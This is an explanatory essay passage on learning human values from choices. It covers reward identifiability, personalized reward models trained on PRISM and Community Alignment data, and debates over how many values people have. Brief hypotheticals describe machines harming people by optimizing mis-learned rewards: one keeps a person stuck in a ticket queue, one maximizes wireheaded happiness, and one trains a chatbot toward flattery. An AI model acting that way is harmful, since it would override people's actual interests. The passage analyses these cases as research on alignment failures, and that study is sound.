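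This is a worst-case bound. It gives the cake-hater and the cake-lover equal weight, although hardly anyone would expect to meet the cake-hater. But a machine that ignores the cake-hater is relying on an assumption about people that it did not learn from their choices.

### Assumptions that restore inference

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. They point out that people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable aim or approximately rational behaviour.

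Quite weak assumptions can rule out rival explanations of the same behaviour. The noisy-choice model with a positive *b* excludes both of the cake-lover's rivals, because the cake-hater would need a negative *b* and the model predicts that someone indifferent between cake and fruit will take each half the time. A learner using this model can also recover the size of each gap, up to the choice of units. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to a learner that starts with no view of human rationality, but a much weaker one if the learner's starting view is roughly correct.

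In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much of a person's irrationality a learner has to get right. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there would be no way to check the learner's answer. They took the standard equation for an optimal agent and altered one part at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. The learner observed each simulated person in 20 random environments and had to infer which of 64 reward functions that person had.

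When the learner had the right model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality revealed more about people's rewards than perfect rationality did, at least at their most informative strength. Many other strengths made inference harder. Irrationality helps when it makes people with different rewards act differently.

A driving simulation shows how this happens. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap between two cars however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but tried to overtake if she cared a lot. The learner considered four possible reward functions. After watching the seven-step planner, it typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. After watching the three-step planner, it gave the true one about 50%.

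### When the learner has the wrong model of people

The advantage disappears if the learner models the bias incorrectly. In another simulation by Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. Across random environments, learners that made this assumption often did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. But learners that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often still did much better than those that assumed noise.

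However, Skalse and Abate prove that even slight errors in the discount factor, or in the account of how actions lead to outcomes, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a related 2023 result in which arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour led to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards when actions varied continuously.

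The simulations and the proofs are compatible, because the simulations average over typical cases while the proofs show that bad cases exist. Skalse and Abate also object that the 2023 work measured errors by the numerical distance between reward functions, which can be large even when both functions lead to the same behaviour. Their own measure avoids this problem, so their results about discounting are harder to dismiss. Many psychologists think that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, so a model with any constant discount factor would be somewhat wrong about most people.

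A learner could instead fit its model of human behaviour to data, as *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes. This requires examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. Researchers can generate such examples for simulated agents, but for real people they would already need to know what those people value.

Another response is to accept the ambiguity and limit the error it can cause. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that most existing methods pick one reward function from the set that fits the evidence and then act as though it were true. It proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the whole set. Suppose the evidence shows only that Ruth's preference for the play over a shift is worth between 0.2 and 1. A learner that picks 0.2 could be wrong by 0.8, while one that picks 0.6 could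 be wrong by at most 0.4.

The remaining 0.4 measures how uninformative the evidence is for that purpose. If another choice narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.6, the worst error would fall to 0.2. A machine could use this measure to decide whether it has enough evidence to act or should ask another question. But the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true reward, so a wrong model of Ruth could invalidate it. If the machine assumed nothing about her rationality, the set would contain every reward function, and the most cautious policy would be something like the coin toss between cake and fruit.

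### Speech, corrections and comparisons

A machine could also ask people what they want and treat each answer as another choice, this time among sentences. If Ruth says "I'd rather have fruit", the learner can estimate how likely she would be to say that under each possible reward function. It can treat a correction the same way. When she pushes a robot's hand away from the cake, she has chosen to push rather than let it continue. Lazzati and Metelli likewise represent comparisons, demonstrations and statements such as "this is worth 80% of that" as constraints on the same reward function.

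Such evidence can quickly resolve the first ambiguity. A learner could find out as much from one sentence about why Ruth takes the bus as from watching what she does under a new timetable. It can also help with the second if people can say how much they care, although one person's "a lot" may be another's "a bit". But speech doesn't resolve the third ambiguity by itself. An anti-rational cake-hater who wanted to be understood would say that he loves cake. The learner has to assume that people's words generally serve their aims, which is another assumption about the planner.

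A learning system also has to know which options the person was choosing from. If the fruit was hidden behind the cake, taking the cake doesn't show that the person prefers cake. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues that found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for inference.

Even honest answers can mislead a learner about what they measure, because people may rate a situation highly only for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a three-state example to prove how much harm this can do. In our theatre version of the example, Ruth gets a reward of 0 on an ordinary day, −1 on a day in the ticket queue and 13 on a day at the play, after which she returns to ordinary days. On each ordinary day there is a 10% chance that a queue opens. If she always joins it and then sees the play, she averages a reward of 1 per day.

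If we count what each state leads to, the queue is 10 points better than an ordinary day, and the play is 12 points better. Suppose a machine fits its reward function to these judgements, giving an ordinary day 0, the queue 10 and the play 12. Under this function, letting Ruth see the play averages less than 2 per day, because she then has to wait for another queue. Keeping her in the queue forever earns 10 per day, so the machine does that, although she gets −1 every day by her own rewards.

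Evidence about how a person reached a decision could distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. A record of her reasoning would show whether she used the cards or his manner to estimate her chances. To get such a record from a human brain, however, a researcher would first have to work out what its activity represents.

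### What a short list of values would change

Suppose psychologists gave the learner a correct list of ten values and a score for how far each option promotes each value. The reward of an option would then be a weighted sum of its ten scores. The learner would need to find only ten weights, rather than a separate number for every state. Nine ratios between the weights would be enough, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank. Placing each of the nine ratios at one of 100 levels would take about 60 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers in total.

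This would greatly reduce the first ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that restricting the possible reward functions never increases the ambiguity and can reduce it. If punctuality were on Ruth's list and riding buses were not, the learner could reject the idea that she values the bus ride itself. It would still need to see situations in which her values conflict, because it can't distinguish generosity from concern for appearances using only ten public fundraising dinners, however short the list is.

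The list would partly resolve the second ambiguity. If the same ten weights apply when Ruth is rested and when she is tired, the learner can compare her choices and work out how much more careless she becomes when tired. But doubling all her weights and halving *b* would leave every choice rate unchanged, so the learner still couldn't tell whether Ruth cares more about the staff-room temperature than Tom does or is just more consistent.

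The list would not remove the third ambiguity. Skalse and Abate find that restricting the possible rewards makes little difference to which errors about human behaviour a learner can tolerate. The list would exclude some degenerate explanations, such as a separate reward for everything a person does. If it also stated that everyone gives each value a positive weight, it would exclude the cake-hater, who must have negative weights. But a creature of habit could rank the ten values in any order and still take the cake. The machine could learn about his ranking from that choice only if it assumed that his values affect what he does, and a list of values doesn't include that assumption.

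## What models trained on people's choices recover

Researchers usually train reward models for chatbots on the assumption that people choose noisily but tend to pick the answer they value more. With this assumption, they can use real choices to find out how much information it takes to predict what different people will prefer. Many use a low-rank reward model, which describes each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few reward functions shared by everyone.

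### From an answer to a score

A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in some recent studies) that represents the text. In the simplest version, each shared reward function scores the answer by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. A particular person's reward for the answer is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it.

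Suppose two shared functions score answers, one for brevity and one for warmth. A curt answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and a kind but rambling one scores 0 and 3. Ruth gives brevity a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5, so the curt answer is worth 2 to her and the kind one 1.5. Tom's weights are 0.2 and 1, so the curt answer is worth 0.4 to him and the kind one 3. Under the noisy-choice model with a *b* of 1, Ruth would pick the curt answer 62% of the time, and Tom would pick the kind one 93% of the time.

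Sharing the functions greatly reduces the number of weights the learner has to estimate. Fitting a separate reward function for each of 1,500 people would take 4,096 weights per person, or about 6.1 million in total. With six shared functions, each person needs only six weights. The functions themselves take another 24,576 weights (6 × 4,096), but the learner estimates these once, from everybody's choices. The total is then about 34,000.

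Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use the same structure for groups instead of individuals. A reward model fitted only to a small minority's judgements is unreliable, so they use functions learned from the whole population. This improved results for minorities in their experiments. But they assume that the groups share traits, so the improvement doesn't show how many traits real people share.

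The number of shared functions, called the rank, depends on how many ways people differ from one another, so it is not a count of the values people have. If everyone had the same ten values and weighed them identically, a single function would describe them all. A low rank is therefore better evidence that people share values than that each person has only a few.

Choices also don't determine which functions are the right ones. We could replace brevity and warmth with two new functions, brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth. Ruth's weights would become 0.75 and 0.25, Tom's would become 0.6 and −0.4, and every prediction would stay the same. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that any reversible mixing of the functions leaves the predictions unchanged if the weights change to match. Researchers have a similar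 freedom in how they divide Schwartz's circle.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

To study differences between people, researchers need to know who made each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers filled in a survey about their background and preferences, then talked to chatbots and rated the replies. The crowdworkers included representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. The designers wanted conversations about values and cultural controversies, where people disagree most, and gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good reply.

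According to Shenfeld and colleagues, participants' prompts in PRISM don't overlap. This makes it harder to compare people. If Ruth rates a reply about immigration and Tom rates one about prayer, their ratings don't directly show whether they would disagree about either.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a second dataset, Community Alignment, after an analysis found that models can't learn some of people's preferences through existing ways of collecting them. The paper treats representing diverse preferences as an intermediate step and doesn't recommend that chatbots follow all of them. Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries, according to Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), who use both datasets in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*.

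### How many functions are enough?

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of shared functions and measured how well the model predicted the preferences of new PRISM users, given 40 answers from each. Adding functions improved the predictions, but only slightly beyond six. The patterns in the training data also became weaker after about the sixth.

However, the preferences came from a language model, GPT-4o, rather than from real people. The method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the profiles of PRISM participants and asked which answer each person would prefer. A profile contained demographic facts, a short statement of the person's values, some details of how they used chatbots, and scores for how much they cared about eight aspects of a chatbot's behaviour, such as creativity and factuality. A language model working from so little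 information would probably produce preferences that vary in only a few ways, whatever the real participants were like. The limit of 40 answers also favours a small number of functions, because each extra function adds another weight to estimate.

A smaller test involved 28 real people, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The system estimated each person's weights from 15 choices, then picked the most suitable of many revised versions of GPT-4o's ordinary answers. In 15 further comparisons, the personalised answers had a win rate of 67% over the ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). A few weights may therefore capture something useful about a real person, but the revised answers could also have won because of changes most people like. Showing volunteers answers chosen for somebody else would have helped to rule this out.

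Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, used PRISM participants' own ratings. To allow for uncertainty about each person's weights on the shared functions, their model represents a person as a region in a space of possible preferences instead of a single point. One participant's region was large because the model had only three comparisons, although all three suggested the same taste. The model had ten comparisons from another participant, but these suggested five different tastes, so the estimate was still fairly uncertain. The model's predictions are also less confident when the shared functions that matter to a person favour different answers.

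This model predicted 61.8% of choices correctly on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a model that ignored who was choosing. The personal weights may not account for all of the difference, because Lee and colleagues also changed the training method to give less influence to uncertain cases. When they undid that change but kept the personal weights, accuracy fell to 58.2%, lower than that of the model that ignored who was choosing.

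The researchers got the best results with 12 shared functions on PRISM and eight on two other datasets. In one of those two, the true number was ten, because they had simulated the users by mixing ten existing reward models in different proportions. They tried only multiples of four, so they could get no closer than eight or 12. The number that predicts best is only a rough guide to the number that produced the choices, because a learner loses little accuracy by merging two functions that nearly always favour the same answers.

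### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

A model with personal weights can beat an older model just by learning better what everyone likes. To find out whether this happens, Eldagla and colleagues divided each person's weights into two parts:

person's weights = shared weights + personal adjustment

Setting every personal adjustment to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population. If accuracy then stays the same, the adjustments weren't improving it. The method also allows negative weights, so one function for warmth can describe both people who like it and people who dislike it.

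They fitted the model to 200 Community Alignment participants who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. They started from an existing reward model, Skywork, which picked the preferred answer in 64.0% of held-out pairs. The new model's accuracy was 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points higher. The personal adjustments contributed −0.07 ± 0.19 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the improvement came from the shared weights, and it was about the same whether the model had one shared function or 20.

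The researchers checked whether they had accidentally suppressed the personal adjustments. Training normally penalises large adjustments, but removing the penalty made no difference. The adjustments also didn't help among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. For 60 people who weren't in the training data, personal adjustments based on five comparisons lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points, though this varied a lot between runs. With 50 comparisons, accuracy was still no better than without personal adjustments.

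A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same null result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with known differences in taste. They invented 60 users who disagreed about 37% of the pairs of answers. They also altered the vectors for PRISM answers as if PRISM's users belonged to two groups with exactly opposite tastes. The table shows how often a reward direction (a set of 4,096 weights) predicted the preferred answer when fitted to everyone and when fitted to each person.

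| Data | One direction for everyone | A direction for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with opposite tastes planted | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |

The method therefore finds personal preferences when they are strong and simple enough. On the unaltered datasets, however, a person's own direction worked no better on average than a random stranger's.

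These findings conflict with earlier claims. *LoRe* (2025), which presented a low-rank method for personalising chatbots, reported better predictions than competing methods for both familiar and new users. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code. It stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify them by this punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the existing reward model. Eldagla and colleagues state, citing private correspondence with the method's creators, that the bug affected the published accuracies.

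Lee and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In their PRISM test, LoRe scored 60.0%, almost exactly the same as the model that ignored who was choosing.

### Why the personal adjustments might not help

Perhaps people want much the same things from a chatbot. Most users prefer a correct, clear answer to a wrong or confusing one, even if they disagree about politics. Selecting only English conversations may also have removed some of the differences in Community Alignment. The model still gets about a third of its predictions wrong, but raters contradict themselves, so many of these errors could be noise that personal tastes wouldn't explain.

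It is also possible that people differ in ways the datasets are too small to show. This is more plausible for PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per person as the Community Alignment sample. The method recovered the planted preferences from only 15 comparisons per person, but those were unusually easy to find because they split people into two groups with opposite tastes. Real people rarely divide that way, and subtler differences would take more data to detect. A shortage of data is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where even the people with the most comparisons showed no benefit. But there were only 37 of them, and the ±0.0019 measures variation between runs of the method, not how much the result might change with 200 different people.

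The vectors could also leave out what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues took them from Skywork without retraining it, and training a model to predict which answers are generally better does little to preserve details that please some people and annoy others. Or the vectors may contain the right information, but the model may combine it too crudely. Suppose Ruth wants short answers on the ward and long ones at home. A single weight for brevity would average these preferences to about zero, and she would seem not to care about length. Lee and colleagues retrained the language model that produces the scores and got a small improvement from their personalised model. This fits this explanation, but their change to the training method makes the improvement hard to interpret.

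Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results concern what this method can recover from these data, and that weaker or differently encoded personal preferences may exist. Asking people the same questions again would help test for such preferences. If a person's earlier answers predicted their later ones better than someone else's answers did, that person would have stable preferences of their own, even if no reward model could represent them. The kidney studies found a modest difference of this kind.

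### Values or style?

Many of the dimensions these models recover concern the style of an answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained their model on simulated users who differed in seven traits, such as how long and how formal they liked answers to be. When GPT-4 labelled the dimensions the model learned, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". This shows that the method can find differences in style when researchers build them into the simulated users. In Lee and colleagues' study, which used real ratings, another language model gave the shared functions labels such as "conversational and natural" and "direct and structured", though one label, "empathetic and principled", is closer to a value.

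*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found a similar mixture inside a reward model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's vectors into thousands of features. GPT-4o described one of these as responding to ethical considerations, including privacy and respect, and another as responding to structured, analytical content. Both were more active in answers that people preferred. But a feature that responds to text about privacy doesn't measure how much privacy any person would give up for convenience.

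Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction in Community Alignment with directions for 11 named concepts. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The shared direction was detectably related to seven of the concepts: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, factuality and (negatively) repetition. It had no detectable relation to safety or to a concept called "values". Length did not explain people's choices, since word count predicted the preferred answer only 50.8% of the time.

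These comparisons suggest that people's shared preferences are largely for well-presented, useful answers, but the evidence is weak. The highest cosine was only 0.08. The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the example texts that defined them. For repetition, example texts from two language models given identical instructions produced partly opposing directions.

The choices on offer also affect which dimensions a learner can find. If two chatbot answers differ only in tone, choosing between them can't reveal much about a person's loyalty or ambition. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to pick each of two options. Their method grouped the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions with plain-language names and scored the options on each. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions resembled a value inventory and included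 moral integrity, social harmony, adherence to tradition and privacy. For chatbot answers, they resembled advice on writing and included conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance.

Neither list shows how many values people have, because the researchers set the number of dimensions in advance and the language model proposed the dimensions without seeing anyone's choices. The lists still help predict choices. In one test, about 150 people made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and a similar number chose between films. A model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

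Part of this advantage does not depend on naming the dimensions. The researchers also tried ten unnamed dimensions, chosen only because the options varied most along them. These predicted film choices about as well as the named ones did, but were less accurate for moral dilemmas. The film choices therefore gave no evidence that "emotional depth" and "action intensity" described people's tastes better than a purely statistical summary would.

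### Predicting choices without recovering values

Two models can predict similar choices even when they represent the reasons for those choices differently. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a shared direction, a set of 4,096 weights, to each half. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%). The scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92, but the cosine between the directions was only 0.37, so their weights were quite different.

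Two learners can weight different qualities of an answer and still score answers similarly if those qualities tend to occur together. Suppose warmth and flattery are separate entries in the vector and have a correlation of 0.92 across a chatbot's answers. If one learner puts all its weight on warmth and another puts all its weight on flattery, their directions are at right angles, but their scores are nearly interchangeable.

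The difference matters when a developer trains a chatbot to produce the answers with the highest scores. Training on the first learner's scores would make the chatbot warmer, while training on the second's would make it more flattering. The chatbot would start to produce answers that were rare in the original data, including very flattering ones with no warmth. The two learners would score these answers very differently, which is the same problem that arose with Ruth's bus when the timetable changed.

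The shared direction learned from PRISM transferred poorly to new data, although reward functions are supposed to carry over to new situations. When Eldagla and colleagues applied it to Community Alignment, it predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the original Skywork model and 70.5% for a direction learned from Community Alignment itself. The two datasets have different participants and different conversations, so the PRISM direction may have failed because people wanted different things or because it relied on features that were useful only in PRISM's conversations. Either problem would cause trouble for a machine that had to act outside its training data.

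Recovery was incomplete even for the invented users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. In tests of whether the method could tell these users apart, it matched only about half to their own planted direction and placed the rest closer to another user's.

Another possible check is to ask people whether a model's account of them is right. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw what the model had inferred from each choice, for example that they liked emotional depth in films, and could confirm or remove the inference. For moral dilemmas, these corrections raised the accuracy of the model's predictions by 4.5 percentage points. For films, they made no reliable difference (−0.7 points), but participants still preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes and rated the model's predictions as more accurate. The summaries may have described something real that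 20 choices were too few to reveal, or people may just prefer a description of themselves that they helped to write.

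## Arguments over whether values form a small set

Two reward models with very different weights can predict nearly the same choices, and the number of values in a value inventory depends on how finely researchers divide them. Neither kind of evidence can settle how many values people have. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have argued about the number on other grounds, including human nature, evolution and what a description is.

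### Berlin's limit

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed that human values are many and often conflict, but that their number is limited. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, put it at "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26", figures that were clearly illustrative. He cared more about what follows from the limit, which is that someone who doesn't hold a value can still understand why another person does.

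Isaiah Berlin thought human nature limits the range of values, because a creature can pursue only certain goals and remain recognisably human. In an address that the New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he imagined meeting people who worship trees. If they said the trees were divine or stood for fertility, he could understand them. If they worshipped the trees only because they were wood, and could give no other reason, he would not know what they meant. Such a goal lies outside what he called the human horizon.

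This supports a boundary, but a bounded set can still be infinite, as the set of numbers between 0 and 1 is. The boundary is also partly a matter of definition, because Berlin would refuse to count anything beyond it as a human value. And if understanding is easy, his test admits a great many values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can understand a person who likes black coffee without seeing any reason to share the taste. Berlin may have meant that we must also feel some attraction to the other person's value ourselves. That would shorten the list, but it's much less obvious that everyone feels some attraction to every human value.

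Berlin also thought that early Romanticism probably created some values. Before the eighteenth century, he claimed, nobody could have accepted that a variety of opinions is good, and nobody gave heretics credit for sincerity. This is consistent with a fixed limit if people had always been capable of valuing sincerity but hadn't yet done so. In that case the finite set includes values that no one has held yet, which a learner can't find by studying people alive today.

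Berlin held that the set of human values is limited, but he denied that they can be measured on a common scale. On his view, nothing measures the relative importance of liberty and equality in the abstract, and no value always comes first. Most learners would store values as a reward function with a fixed weight for each, which assumes such a measure. If he is right, these learners could not find correct weights even if they had the complete list of values.

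### Yudkowsky and the missing ingredient

In *Complexity of value* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specified them would be long. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. Its 18 entries include life, health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could encode the list in a page of code.

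The list would be shorter if some values were only means to others, for example if people wanted freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky tests this by looking for a more efficient route to happiness. A powerful machine whose only goal was happiness would ignore freedom and produce a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to this outcome must care about something besides happiness.

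The test exposes many false reductions, but it depends on the reader's reaction to a strange case, and a determined hedonist could accept the brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* remarks that almost any philosopher's answer to what is good in itself appears on Frankena's list. The list therefore combines the answers of people who disagree. A philosopher who thought only pleasure was good in itself would find it there and treat most of the other entries as ways of getting it.

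Yudkowsky's second argument is that most strings of data don't compress. He says that fewer than one in 1,024 files of 1,000 bytes could be shortened to 990. The true proportion is far smaller, about one in 10²⁴, because ten bytes is 80 bits. But the calculation applies only to files picked at random. A few laws of motion can greatly compress a long table of planetary positions. Yudkowsky accepts that finding out facts has a simple core of this kind, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and he thinks this is why brains that evolved to find fruit could go on to discover relativity. The dispute is over whether values have such a core too, and a calculation about random files can't settle that.

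His best-known claim is that value is fragile. In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

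Some critics reply that a mind without boredom would still seek novelty, because exploration is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky answers that such a mind would explore only while exploring was useful, then go back to the best thing it had found.

Complex values aren't necessarily fragile, though, because fragility depends on how the parts combine. Suppose Ruth has nine free hours a week and cares equally about company, rest and music. A machine with a correct model of her values would give her three hours of each. A machine whose model left out music would give her 4.5 hours each of company and rest, and no music. If her satisfaction is the product of the three amounts, it falls from 27 to 0. If instead each activity adds the square root of its hours, her satisfaction falls from 5.2 to 4.2, a loss of 18%. Yudkowsky claims only that some omissions are ruinous, and consciousness is a convincing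 example. The damage also depends on how much the machine controls. A machine that planned every hour of Ruth's life could do far more harm by leaving out music than one that ordered her groceries.

### Is a long list a long description?

Frankena's list is short in English, at about 80 words, and becomes long only for a reader who doesn't know what friendship is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny programs receiving high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a convincing simulation. Each correction adds a fact the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

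The number of entries on a list does not determine the length of its description. A few lines of code can generate the first million prime numbers. "Whatever Ruth would approve of" is a single entry, but spelling it out could take a complete account of Ruth. Frankena's 18 entries could therefore have a short description or an extremely long one.

The length of the description also depends on what the program is allowed to do. Yudkowsky concedes that a very small program might specify human values by rerunning evolution until something like humanity appeared. He excludes this because it would take an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. He claims that no short program that specifies human values would be both feasible and ethical to run.

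He is also describing a machine that has to be complete when its builders finish it, with no further look at people. If a machine can watch people and ask them questions, the complexity of their values suggests that it will need a lot of data, but doesn't show that the data are missing.

### A bottleneck in the genes

Others think human motivation has a compact underlying structure. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (Zarncke, 2026) argues that evolution had to steer behaviour through a few narrow channels, so that a tiny genetic change could alter behaviour locally. If so, a few basic dimensions of motivation lie behind the variety of things people pursue. Zarncke thinks value learning is feasible only because of this, and that we should expect human values to be inconsistent because a lot of information passes through a small channel.

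He supports this with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations a learner needs from an expert:

*m* ≥ 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k* / δ)

Here *m* is the number of demonstrations, each a separate run of the expert's behaviour, and *k* is the number of features that the reward depends on. As before, γ is the discount factor. The loss we will tolerate is ε, and δ is the chance that the method fails. Zarncke sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With γ at 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, 1,000 features give

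2,000 / (0.1 × 0.01)² × ln(40,000) ≈ 21 billion

Ten features give about 120 million. From this he claims that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion samples and that a bottleneck would cut that number by a factor of about 200. He says he is confident of the direction but not the numbers, and his caution is justified.

The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and Zarncke uses the word "suffices" in the footnote, so the formula can't show that a learner needs "at least" that many.

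The tolerance is also much stricter than he describes. ε is an amount of total reward, and an expert who earns up to 1 at every step can collect up to 1 / (1 − γ) = 100. An ε of 0.1 therefore allows a loss of 0.1% of that maximum, not the 10% he describes. Allowing a 10% loss means setting ε to 10, which cuts every figure by a factor of 10,000.

Most of the advantage of having few features comes from the method of proof. The learner estimates how much of each feature the expert typically collects, and the proof requires more precise estimates as the number of features grows. The proof is valid, but the extra precision is unnecessary because the formula assumes that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. If every estimate is off by at most 5, the weighted total is also off by at most 5, however many features there are. Redoing the calculation this way removes the first *k* from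 the formula.

| Calculation (γ = 0.99) | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Zarncke's settings | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Tolerating a loss of 10% of the possible total | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| The same tolerance, without the unnecessary precision | 1,200 | 2,100 |

In the last row, multiplying the number of features by a hundred less than doubles the number of demonstrations needed. But the formula guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the expert in the same environment, which it can do without finding the expert's weights. Someone who wants to recover values needs the weights themselves, and those get harder to find with every dimension. By the earlier calculation, finding ten weights takes about 60 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers, and finding 1,000 would take about 6,600. Zarncke is therefore still right about the direction of the effect,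 but this formula isn't evidence for it.

The formula also assumes that the learner already has the list of features. If ten drives produce Ruth's behaviour and nobody knows which ten, the learner has to discover them first, which may be the harder part.

Zarncke also cites studies of language models, including one in which four dimensions inside a model, carrying about 15% of the variation, reproduced nearly the whole effect of training it on people's preferences. A commenter under his essay objects that this measures the wrong thing. The commenter argues that a model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, but that direction works because the rest of the model already contains the concept, and one number wouldn't tell an alien what an elephant is. Another commenter suggests a rough upper limit of about 8 gigabytes, far more than a page of code, because a model with 8 billion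 parameters stores some decent approximation of goodness in that space, along with everything else it has learned.

The step from genes to values also has a gap. People learn most of what they care about from their upbringing and surroundings, which contain much more information than their genes do. A simple drive for approval could make one child care about chess and another about military honour. A person could therefore be born with only a few drives and still have complicated values at 40. Zarncke himself mentions an estimate that the brain's innate steering system would fill thousands of lines of code, so the drives may not be simple either.

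### Values that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, attributes the compactness of values to how people reason. He uses "value" for a person's attitude to any outcome they would care about, which is closer to a preference than to a broad goal. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show. He has never met French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone wants, such as health.

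His main example is a woman called Miriam who gets vaccinated against flu. A learner that simply credits her with liking what she chooses would conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine will help. A learner that understood this could also predict that she would avoid a coughing colleague. De Font-Reaulx's formula makes the value of an outcome the sum of two parts:

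value = intrinsic value + impact on other outcomes

The impact is the difference the outcome makes, in the person's own opinion, to the chances of other things they care about. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The impact is then

(0.08 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = 12

If she dislikes needles and the injection is worth −3, being vaccinated is worth 9 overall and she goes. If she wanted the same things but believed that the vaccine did nothing, being vaccinated would be worth −3 and she would stay at home.

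Differences in belief help to explain how a short list of values could produce varied behaviour. Berlin made a similar point about the Nazis. He detested their values but thought that a person with enough false beliefs about the world could come to hold them while remaining human.

But the method needs both Miriam's final values and her beliefs about what leads to what, and her choice doesn't reveal them separately. A flu worth −20 and a vaccine she thinks cuts her risk by 60 percentage points would also give an impact of 12. Someone would have to ask her about the vaccine, or already know what people like her tend to believe. De Font-Reaulx proposes to draw on such prior information. He leaves open what a machine should do when the beliefs are false, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

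He concludes that the claim of irreducible complexity is false, but his argument doesn't establish that. It shows that people derive many of their values from other values. It doesn't show how many values are not derived this way, and the items on Frankena's list are supposed to be the underived ones. Whether there are 18 of these or 122, the learner still has to find each one without deriving it from another value.

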